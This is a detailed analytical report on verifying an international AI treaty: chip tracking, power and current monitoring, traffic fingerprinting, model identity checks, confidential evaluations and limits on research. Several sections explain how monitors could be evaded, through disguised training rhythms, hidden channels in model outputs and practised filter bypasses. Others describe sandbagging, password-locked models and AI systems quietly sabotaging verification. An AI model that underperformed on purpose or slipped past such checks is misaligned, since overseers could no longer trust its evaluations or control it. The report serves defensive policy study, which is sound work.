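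Nuclear inspections have shown that relying on declarations is risky. In the late 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on checking individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to assess each state as a whole, using a much wider range of information. For AI, that would mean comparing chip sales with building permits, electricity use, satellite images and reports from insiders. If a company had declared 5,000 chips but built enough cooling for 50,000, inspectors would have good reason to visit.

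### Training spread over many small sites

Searching for large buildings works best if a forbidden training run has to take place in one. Until recently it mostly did, because training needs fast connections between chips. Researchers have since found ways for distant groups of chips to train a model together while exchanging much less data. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI*, described a Google DeepMind method that made such training use bandwidth 100 times more efficiently. Clark pointed out that a lot of AI policy assumes governments can control AI by monitoring large data centres.

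Searching buildings would be of little use if each site were no bigger than a container. The draft by Scher and colleagues already forbids training across a network of small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the original wording made this ban hard to enforce. A violation would be hard to prove at any one site, because an inspector would see no more chips than the rules allow and the owner could deny that the site was part of anything larger.

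MIRI simulated such networks and decided to add a limit on memory. An unregistered site could have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. The original limit covered only speed, so an owner could keep more chips at one site by choosing ones with a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and increase the number of sites needed fivefold, to tens of thousands.

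An operation of that size would be hard to keep secret even if satellites missed it, because technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and the draft treaty offers incentives and protection to people who report violations. If there were 20,000 sites and each had a one in a thousand chance of being reported each year, inspectors would learn of about 20 a year. They could then look for evidence connecting one site to the others. MIRI would also rely on challenge inspections, and on registering most chips at the start so that few would be left for a secret network.

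MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such a network could stay hidden. This is plausible for a very large network, but the figures come from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, and MIRI is defending a draft it wrote. A smaller run would need fewer sites and people. Koopmanschap and Barten add that low-bandwidth training could use consumer graphics chips, which their analysis leaves out. These chips are much more numerous than specialised AI chips and would be much harder to register.

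A chip registry would show 10,000 chips missing whether they were in one building or spread across a thousand. As distributed training improves, a verifier would therefore have to rely more on chip tracking and informants, and less on satellites.

### Searching another state's territory

Unlike a structure on the deep seabed or a satellite in orbit, a data centre on a state's own territory is closed to foreign observers, except by satellite. Aircraft take better pictures but need permission to enter the airspace. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that in 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight over Memphis showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing turbines after the public complained. A foreign inspectorate would need the host government's consent for a similar flight over China or the United States.

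Making an advanced AI chip usually involves companies in several countries, so no single government can easily hide how many chips there are. This gives an AI verifier a starting point that the navies of 1971 lacked. A seabed missile silo also has a supply chain, but it may run entirely through shipyards and weapons plants that belong to the state under suspicion.

In this respect chips are more like satellites. In the 1960s the United States could count Soviet satellites without seeing inside them, and a chip registry could give inspectors a similar count of new AI hardware from the day it opened. But American radars and telescopes were tracking satellites almost from the first launch, whereas some 20 million H100-equivalents would already be in use when a chip registry opened. Governments could keep that unregistered stock from growing by starting the registry before they agree on a ban.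 The United States already has a reason to do this because of its export controls, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest using those controls to test the methods a later agreement would need.

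## Checking what a declared data centre is running

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a declared data centre, they still have to find out what the chips are running. They need evidence that does not depend on trusting the operator and does not expose the operator's models or its customers' data.

### Declaring the work and repeating some of it

Most proposals first make the operator commit to an account of its work, before anyone checks it. During a training run, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records which data it used between snapshots. It then calculates a hash, a short string of digits, from each of these files and sends the verifier only the hashes. Nobody can work back from a hash to the file, so the verifier learns nothing about the model. Anyone who has the file can recalculate its hash, and the slightest change to the file produces a different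 hash, so a later check would reveal any change to the records.

Later, the verifier picks a few stretches of the training run at random. The operator loads the snapshot from the start of each stretch, along with the data and code, onto a computer that both sides trust. That computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the next snapshot. If the operator had been training a different model, the weights should not match.

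Random sampling limits how much inspectors have to check, as it does when they recall chips at random. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 samples would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had falsified one record in a thousand. The number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

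The method goes back to 2021, when Jia and colleagues showed how a developer could prove that it had trained a particular model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit turned this into a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises it, software built into each chip would save and hash the snapshots. Inspectors would then examine the logs from a sample of chips, and the two sides would repeat the work on a neutral cluster. Shavit also considered zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, but judged them too inefficient at this scale. He left a provably secure protocol to later research.

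That research is unfinished. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same sum if they add the numbers in a different order, because the rounding differs. The comparison therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest operator could try to forge records that fall within it. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems. Software that gives exactly the same answer every time would let the verifier tighten the tolerance. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software of this kind for a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

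In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the trusted computer's chips, while the operator guards the room around them and controls everything that leaves it. A test's only output might be the word "pass" or "fail". The verifier would want to use the same kind of chip as the operator so that it can repeat the work closely, but a chip from the operator's country might contain a hidden flaw that falsifies the result. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips as well.

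Even a perfect match would not rule out another job that the operator had left out of the record.

### Six layers of checks

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues included re-running in a larger scheme. They use "layer" to mean a set of checks that could verify an agreement from end to end, so each layer has to deal with false declarations, unreported jobs and hidden clusters.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
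|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record what they run and sign the record | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned equipment |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat samples of it | The estimates are rough |
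| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers of checks are better than one only if they do not all fail together. If three layers each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, a violation would have less than a 3 per cent chance of escaping all three. But a government that controlled who entered the building might weaken the sensors, the taps and the interviews at once.

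The layers that rely on people could start first, since they need no new technology. A large AI project involves many potential informants. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. But a covert team would be smaller and more carefully chosen. Baker and colleagues also expect that AI systems could take over much of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

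The operator may fear that the sensors and taps are spying devices. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a single simple design, publish it, take apart a random sample of the finished devices and keep all of them off the internet. The verifier would seal the devices and inspect some of the seals to check for tampering by the operator.

### A meter beside the machines

The sensors come closest of these methods to the Seabed Treaty's right to observe without interfering. A meter clamped around a power cable does not slow the machines or read their memory, and its readings do not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls.

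Inspectors would need the owner's permission to keep a meter in a data centre, whereas a ship needs no such permission to sail above the seabed. An AI agreement would have to grant them access, and they would have to return to check that the meter was still in place and working.

A meter that interferes with nothing can still reveal more than intended. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of AI models. An operator will therefore care how fast a meter takes readings and how close it is to the chips. A slow meter on the supply to a whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on one chip.

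### The rhythm of training

A slow power meter may be enough to detect a large training run, because training makes a site's power rise and fall in a regular pattern. Each chip first processes its own share of the data, drawing close to full power. The chips then exchange their results so that they can all make the same correction to the weights, and their power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange. No chip can start the next round until the slowest has finished, so the whole cluster's power rises and falls together, about once per second, throughout training. A data centre that answers questions usually shows no such pattern, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work changes from one step to the next.

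Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because one overheating chip or congested cable can slow every round for tens of seconds to hours. A simple test for a steady frequency found 98 per cent of simulated training runs when the rhythm was constant, but only 23 per cent when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles per second.

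Their detector follows the rhythm as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. Within each frame it measures the strength of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical level in that frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

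A real rhythm changes slowly, so a path can stay on it with few jumps and score highly. In random noise, the strong frequencies are scattered, so any path must jump often or pass through weak ones. Engineers first developed this kind of tracking for passive sonar, which detects ships and submarines by their sound.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm to go off in 1 per cent of five-minute periods when a site was running only what it had declared. At that false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted widely. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When each reading covered a full second, detection fell to 32 per cent, because the high and low parts of a round largely cancelled out. The monthly totals on an electricity bill would be useless for the same reason.

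An operator can try to disguise the rhythm. Of the eight kinds of disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested, only one hid most of the five-minute periods from the tracker, up to 73 per cent of them in its strongest form. But a large training run lasts for days or months, so a verifier can combine weak evidence from many periods. A test that did this caught 87 per cent of the runs using the strongest disguise within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run. Nearly all of the rest would have escaped this test however long it went on.

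The disguise also makes training less efficient. In experiments on a model with 30 million weights, the form that was hardest to detect needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same quality. Another form needed 267 per cent more, and the day-long test detected every run using it within six hours. If the 93 per cent figure held for large models, a covert run that would take 1,000 H100s one month without the disguise would take nearly two months with it. Nobody has shown that it does, and an operator might find a disguise that needs less extra compute.

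All these detection rates come from simulated power data. The training simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues could not test it against the power records of whole sites, which companies keep private. They built the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. This matters for the false-alarm rate because some lawful work also produces regular power cycles. Servers that process prompts in large batches may repeat the same steps at regular intervals, and power management on a single A100 produced its own cycle every two or three seconds. An alarm therefore shows that power use at the site is repeating as it does in training, and inspectors would still have to find the cause.

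Inspectors could keep a list, for each site, of the patterns of power use that harmless work produces. The list would not help where an agreement permits small training runs, because the pattern does not show how large a run is. Some data centres may also install batteries to smooth their demand on the grid, and the meter would then have to sit between the batteries and the chips.

### How much work a power meter can miss

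A site's total energy use might seem a good guide to how much computing it has done. But the energy that a chip spends on one operation depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the voltage, and the operator controls all three. On an Nvidia A100, the most expensive operations took about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used such measurements to work out how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss:

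largest hidden work = (*a* × declared operations + *b*) ÷ *c*

Here *a* is the difference between the most and least energy a declared operation might use, *b* is the uncertainty in the energy the chip uses for everything else, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation might use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the verifier knows which number format the declared work used. On the A100, each declared operation could then take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden one could take as little as 0.51. The gap of 1.09 picojoules is enough to pay for two hidden operations. The limit falls as the verifier learns or assumes more:

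| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads the team measured | 7.1% |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 5.9% |

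The first figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. Real operators may not be able to reach that limit, but in a test on an A100, the team ran hidden work equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what honest work could have used.

The lower figures depend on conditions that a verifier cannot yet meet. Re-running the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the speed and voltage at which the operator's chip ran it, and no method for measuring these from outside is ready. Without such a method, Kimpson and colleagues put the limit at about 100 per cent even after re-running.

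Whether 5.9 per cent would be good enough depends on the rule. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, it would equal 590 chips running at top speed, which could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 20 days. The same chips would need more than 50 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest limit proposed so far. This is only an illustration, because the 5.9 per cent figure comes from single chips of an older type and nobody has worked out the equivalent for a whole site.

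### The current drawn by a single chip

A probe close to a chip can pick up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 other tasks. A program trained on these recordings could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in the recordings it had learned from. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's weights.

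The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. Their final detector caught at least 98 per cent of these recordings for every type of disguise, but only after they added a rule aimed at the type that was hardest to detect. Before that, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent of recordings with that disguise. A detector that learns to recognise violations is therefore weakest against tricks its designers did not expect.

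Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor in November that needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the supply current while the chip does its declared work, and a program later flags anything that looks different. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, typically within three seconds. The shortest episodes lasted about five seconds.

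An alarm from this monitor means that the chip has done something its operator did not declare, but not necessarily that it has trained a model. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The operator might have a good explanation, such as a mistake in the declaration or an urgent repair, so inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions.

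The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so this is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in a busy data centre. The monitor also needs recordings of every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out the reading of prompts, it flagged all prompt reading as a violation. Recordings from a single day were not enough either, because a version based on a few minutes of text generation flagged 29 per cent of text generation on other days.

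Work left out of the recordings sets off alarms that inspectors can investigate. But if the operator manages to run training while the verifier is making the recordings, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. They should also run known training occasionally to check that the monitor raises an alarm, although Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could pass such a test and still miss better hidden work.

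Both studies used one chip, whereas a large AI cluster has tens of thousands. Baker and colleagues think that precise checks might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less exact. Single-chip results are also weak evidence of how power use rises and falls across a whole site, because a lone chip has no others to wait for. On one A100, the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their tracker on a group of chips but do not yet have the equipment.

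### Fingerprinting the network traffic

Someone who trains a forbidden model in a monitored data centre will usually want to take the model or its outputs out. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would make this difficult. It would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of everything that passes. The verifier would receive only the hashes and their arrival times, while the operator would have to store the data. The verifier could later challenge any hash, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate secure facility and show that declared work had produced it.

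The two sides would not need a processor that they both trust. Passive splitters would divide the light in the optical fibres. This would let the operator see exactly what went to the verifier, and let the verifier check that nobody had altered it. The device would also overwrite parts of the traffic that could carry a hidden message, such as the arbitrary numbers that label a connection. If one side chose the replacement numbers, it could hide messages in them. Each side would therefore commit to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

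The largest remaining leak is in the answers that the data centre sends to its customers. Because re-running a model does not reproduce its answers exactly, an operator could use the small permitted differences to carry about a tenth of a bit of hidden information per token. For a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

That would be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip answers customers at full speed and the operator controls all the answers, but such a site would have little capacity left for training. More exact re-running would reduce the leak.

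The device would not stop the hidden work, and the results of some research might fit into a short message. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building has no other connection, such as a concealed radio. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation at about 39 million bits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 billion. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

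### Checks built into the chips

With meters and taps, inspectors have to infer what a chip is doing from outside. A chip that kept its own records could show directly which code and data it had used. It would not start with unapproved system software, and it would log its work and sign the log with a secret key that the owner could not read. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. It could also protect secrets, because some chips can already test one party's model with another party's questions without revealing either to the other side. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

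Today's chips are not secure enough to be trusted against a determined government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Nvidia's H100 counts its operations, but the counters are meant for finding faults, and software can access them. An operator who controls the software could make a chip report false readings or replay old ones from permitted work. China and the United States would also have reason to distrust each other's chips if those chips reported on their owners.

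Flaws in a chip's circuits usually cannot be repaired after it leaves the factory. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware measures for readiness and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including secure counting of operations and proof of what a chip has trained, are among the least developed. It cites one estimate that chipmakers would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use.

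The same paper argues that governments should not wait for a chip that nobody can tamper with, because it would be enough if tampering left traces that inspectors could find. Nuclear inspectors use seals in this way. Checks could start sooner with such chips, but inspectors would have to keep visiting the site to look for the traces.

Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work. In one design, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. Without licences, it would be of little use to anyone running a hidden data centre, which outside meters cannot reach. But whoever issued the licences could also switch off another country's computers in a dispute, and few governments would accept that. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the operator's own side issues the licences and the verifier can see each one but cannot block it.

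## Bans on deployment, on capabilities and on research

Inspectors can learn a good deal about a large training run by counting chips, metering power and repeating the training. These checks help much less when an agreement forbids governments to run a certain model, give any model a certain ability, or look for better training methods. Breaking such a ban may take far fewer chips than a large training run, and the forbidden work can look like permitted work even to someone who can read the code.

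### Running a finished model

Training a model with 400 billion weights can occupy 10,000 H100s for more than three months, but running it takes far fewer chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep 16 H100s undeclared, and at one byte per weight the model fits easily in their memory. At two operations per weight for each token, and only 10 per cent utilisation, those chips could produce about 2,000 tokens a second, or 170 million a day, which would be plenty for a team of hackers or weapons designers.

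*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons why rules on deployment are generally harder to verify than rules on development. Inspectors may have to see what people ask a model, which is often private or secret. The same request can be lawful from one person and unlawful from another. For example, a company looking for flaws in its own software may type exactly what a criminal would. Even a few answers may also help someone build a weapon.

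Random checks are therefore likely to miss forbidden answers when there are few of them. If inspectors examine one answer in a thousand, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 forbidden answers, but only a 1 per cent chance if there are ten. Harack and colleagues would require the operator to commit to a hash of each exchange before the inspectors choose, so that the operator couldn't later alter the chosen exchanges without detection, but this doesn't make the sample any larger.

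### Confirming which model is answering

An agreement might allow a declared service to run only models that inspectors have approved. Inspectors could check this by putting the same question to the service and to a trusted copy of the approved model, then comparing the answers. But rounding differences can make identical models give different answers, just as they can make repeated training runs differ. In one experiment, researchers turned off a model's deliberate randomness and asked it the same question 1,000 times, and it still gave 80 different answers.

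Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way around this. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total:

chosen token = the token with the largest (score + *T* × noise)

*T* is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The noise is generated from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise exactly. The verifier feeds the service's answer into the trusted copy, adds the same noise, and measures how far each token falls short of the highest total. The shortfall is zero if both sides pick the same token, which happened more than 98 per cent of the time. The verifier can process a whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

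With 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could almost always tell when a service was using a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, a rise in *T* from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to distinguish from ordinary rounding when the service and the verifier used different chips. Exact repetition would remove much of this uncertainty, and *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, have adopted a method that provides it.

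A rival government is unlikely to hand over a trusted copy of its best model, but outsiders can still test a public service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies the model behind a service from the distribution of one-word answers it gives when asked the same trivial question many times. The paper argues that a dishonest provider could hardly fake this distribution without imitating the whole model. Like observation on the seabed, the method needs no permission from the operator, but it works only on services that outsiders can use.

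Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm which model ran without revealing its weights, but they have been slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. *Sable* (2026) reduced the time per weight and token by a factor of 40 to 64, partly through newer hardware, but does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes a few milliseconds, but its proofs are larger and its guarantee does not rest on cryptography alone.

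*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the calculations behind each answer. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Reducing that tolerance to a tenth would make the proofs about 6.6 times as expensive. Song designed the system for customers who fear that a company is selling them a cheaper model than it advertises. Such cheating usually affects most of the calculation, but a government hiding a few forbidden answers might need to change much less.

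Like repeated training, these methods cannot reveal work left out of the record, such as answers that a banned model gives to the army. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

### Checking that a safeguard is on

A treaty might allow a powerful model to run only behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that proves such a filter was running. The operator loads a public filter into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The hardware then signs a statement containing a hash of the filter's code and a hash of the question and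 answer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the code's hash with that of the published version.

In the team's tests, this check caught every attempt to alter the filter, the signed statement or the answer. The system added 34 per cent to response times on average. But one of the filters recognised only 54 per cent of unsafe material, and because its code is public, an operator can practise getting past it. An operator could therefore prove that the safeguard was on, as a treaty might require, and still obtain dangerous answers.

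### After the weights are public

If a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can count the copies or recall them. Users can run the model without its filters and train away many of its refusals. Inspectors could still require declared data centres to run only approved models. But to enforce a ban on using the published model anywhere else, they would in effect have to search every computer able to run it.

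A ban on releasing weights would be among the easiest to verify, because anyone can download published weights, but inspectors would discover a breach only when it was too late to undo. Harack and colleagues mention early work on models that resist further training, which might make published weights less dangerous. They say the approach needs much more study, and such models would also be harder to repair if users found a fault.

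### Weapons in the field

Harack and colleagues are most pessimistic about verifying rules on AI in mobile devices such as autonomous weapons. They think five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but that verification of AI weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

Secrecy is the main political obstacle to verification. To show that the AI in a drone cannot fire without a human, a government might have to reveal how the drone's electronics work, and an enemy could use almost any detail of the design to defeat the drone. The government could instead show that the drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy, but this would reveal much the same information. Even a drone that passed inspection could take orders from an AI system elsewhere while in radio contact.

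Software adds a second difficulty, because the owner can change it after the inspectors leave. Harack and colleagues describe hardware that would show which model a weapon had loaded, or lock one model to one weapon, but nobody is known to have built it. Locking would also prevent the updates that armed forces rely on. Weapons could instead keep sealed logs for a neutral body to examine later, perhaps years after a war. The logs might deter some misuse, but human examiners would learn about the owner's operations, and other governments may not want to wait so long.

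States discussing autonomous weapons have mostly settled for each applying its own interpretation of the rules through its own procedures. Other governments can see very little of how it does so.

### Testing a rival's model

If an agreement banned an AI ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, inspectors would have to test models for it. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: the inspectors must know they have the right model, the two sides must not learn each other's secrets, and the test has to work.

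The tester also has reason to keep its questions secret because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, a developer who knew them could train the model to do badly on them.

In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported a test in which both sides kept their secrets. It took place in a secure enclave on one H100:

1. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software, and both sides check that it is the software they agreed on.
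2. The owner sends in the encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Where part of the code is secret, a program confirms that the hidden part uses only functions that cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's pilot with Anthropic in 2024 had used only GPT-2, a small public model, and five questions.

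The two sides still needed a good deal of trust. Some of Google's code could not be inspected and was not limited to the approved functions. Google also owned the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the enclave's signature. The non-profit testing group AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, but the Chinese government probably would not. Enclaves protect secrets only if the chipmaker and the computer's owner do not work together against the user, and a determined government might break into today's chips anyway.

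Harack and colleagues would therefore move the test to a neutral data centre that the rival governments build, inspect and guard together. A hash recorded at the owner's ordinary data centre would show whether the model brought to the neutral site was the one in use. They think a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years. But they say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build a neutral site secure enough for such sensitive work.

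A secret test also raises doubts about the tester. Questions that supposedly measure knowledge of biological weapons might really measure how useful the model is to an army. Harack and colleagues suggest checking secret tests against public ones that both sides have examined. The result should be as brief as possible, because a rival could learn from a detailed score how strong the model was.

### Abilities that a test can miss

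A model that gives a working answer to a dangerous question has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The testers may have asked badly, or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes three possible causes: the model hides what it can do, the developer causes the problem by accident through poor training, or someone trains the model to deceive the testers.

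The most important problem for a treaty is that a model's abilities can be hidden deliberately. Researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase were six words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possibilities, far too many for testers to try. Ordinary models can also underperform on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models took a general knowledge exam and were then told to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also better at hiding what they knew.

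Testers can look inside a model for signs of deception, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such detectors work differently from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they were not built for. Testers can also train the model briefly on the forbidden subject to bring out a hidden ability. This requires the owner to give testers much more access than asking the model questions does, and it would fail on a model built to resist further training.

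A test can therefore prove a violation much more easily than compliance. Inspectors could reduce the doubt by also checking the training records, since a developer would have to train the model to recognize its password at some point. But the records would have to be complete, and that training might take very little compute.

### Controlled and banned research

Half of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size, but still thinks governments could check a good deal (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026).

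The draft treaty divides restricted research into controlled research, which may go ahead under monitoring, and banned research, which may not take place. Scher does not decide which topics belong in each category. People doing controlled research would have the skills to do banned research and a good excuse for owning the equipment, so their organisations would have to declare themselves and admit inspectors. Inspectors looking for banned research elsewhere would have no declaration to start from.

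Scher lists 28 possible measures, five of which are aids or preventive steps more than ways to check compliance. At declared organisations, AI systems could screen code for forbidden methods and report only their findings. Human auditors could work there full time, as American inspectors have at nuclear power plants since 1978. Researchers could also be required to register their plans in advance, so that any unregistered project would be a violation, whatever its subject.

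To find secret projects, Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, along with interviews and search warrants. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers with someone from the researchers' own country present to prevent abuse, although this might discourage a frightened witness from talking. Scher lists lie detector results as a possible reason to investigate further, but scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable.

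Scher's case that such checks could work depends partly on the small number of experts. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to identify and monitor many of them. Making the research a crime would also deter most of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Such a fall is more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret government project, whose staff would have official protection. The Soviet biological weapons programme had run for about 15 years before a senior insider defected and revealed its scale.

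Monitoring compute also helps because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a large cluster. If inspectors reviewed the training code on every monitored cluster, they could look for methods that nobody had published or declared. The team would then find it hard to use a secret discovery on the largest machines without exposing itself. It could still use the discovery on hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

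### When AI systems do the research

Leading AI companies are trying to automate the work of their researchers. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but Scher points out that it would need only chips if AI systems could do the research.

Checks that depend on people would weaken most if AI systems replaced most of a secret project's staff. If each person had a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent with 200 people. If ten people and a large number of AI systems did the same work, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. Tracking known experts would also reveal little about a project that employed hardly any of them.

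Automation could make inspection easier inside declared organisations. AI systems can leave a complete record of their work, and people are less likely to object to constant monitoring of a machine than of a scientist. Inspectors could run a classifier, a program that sorts text by subject, on everything the models read and write. But users might disguise forbidden research. Scher also notes that nearly all the relevant chips would have to be monitored, because a model can run on so few.

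The AI systems used for verification would also need checking. Scher warns that they might be tricked or might sabotage the verification. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies a similar danger by training models to scan code for security flaws and leave out the ones that are hardest to find. Such a model would look competent to anyone who checked only whether it reported the easier flaws.

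Governments might instead prevent models from doing the research. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work. A state with the weights could try to train the refusal away. Scher also considers letting chips run only models that cannot do restricted research, but nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

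Scher is uncertain how easy a research ban would be to verify, and warns that governments could misuse some of the powers used to verify it for political repression or to suppress lawful research. The risk is greatest for measures such as searches and monitoring scientists' devices. It is lower for whistleblower programmes, but automation would make those programmes less effective.

### What each ban leaves to see

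The table ranks the bans from most to least visible. The order is a judgement and would change if inspectors gained access to more sites.

| Ban | What outsiders or inspectors can see | What stays hidden | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | The published file | Later copies | None |
| Running an unapproved model in a declared service | The data centre and a sample of answers | Answers left out of the record | Warhead in a satellite |
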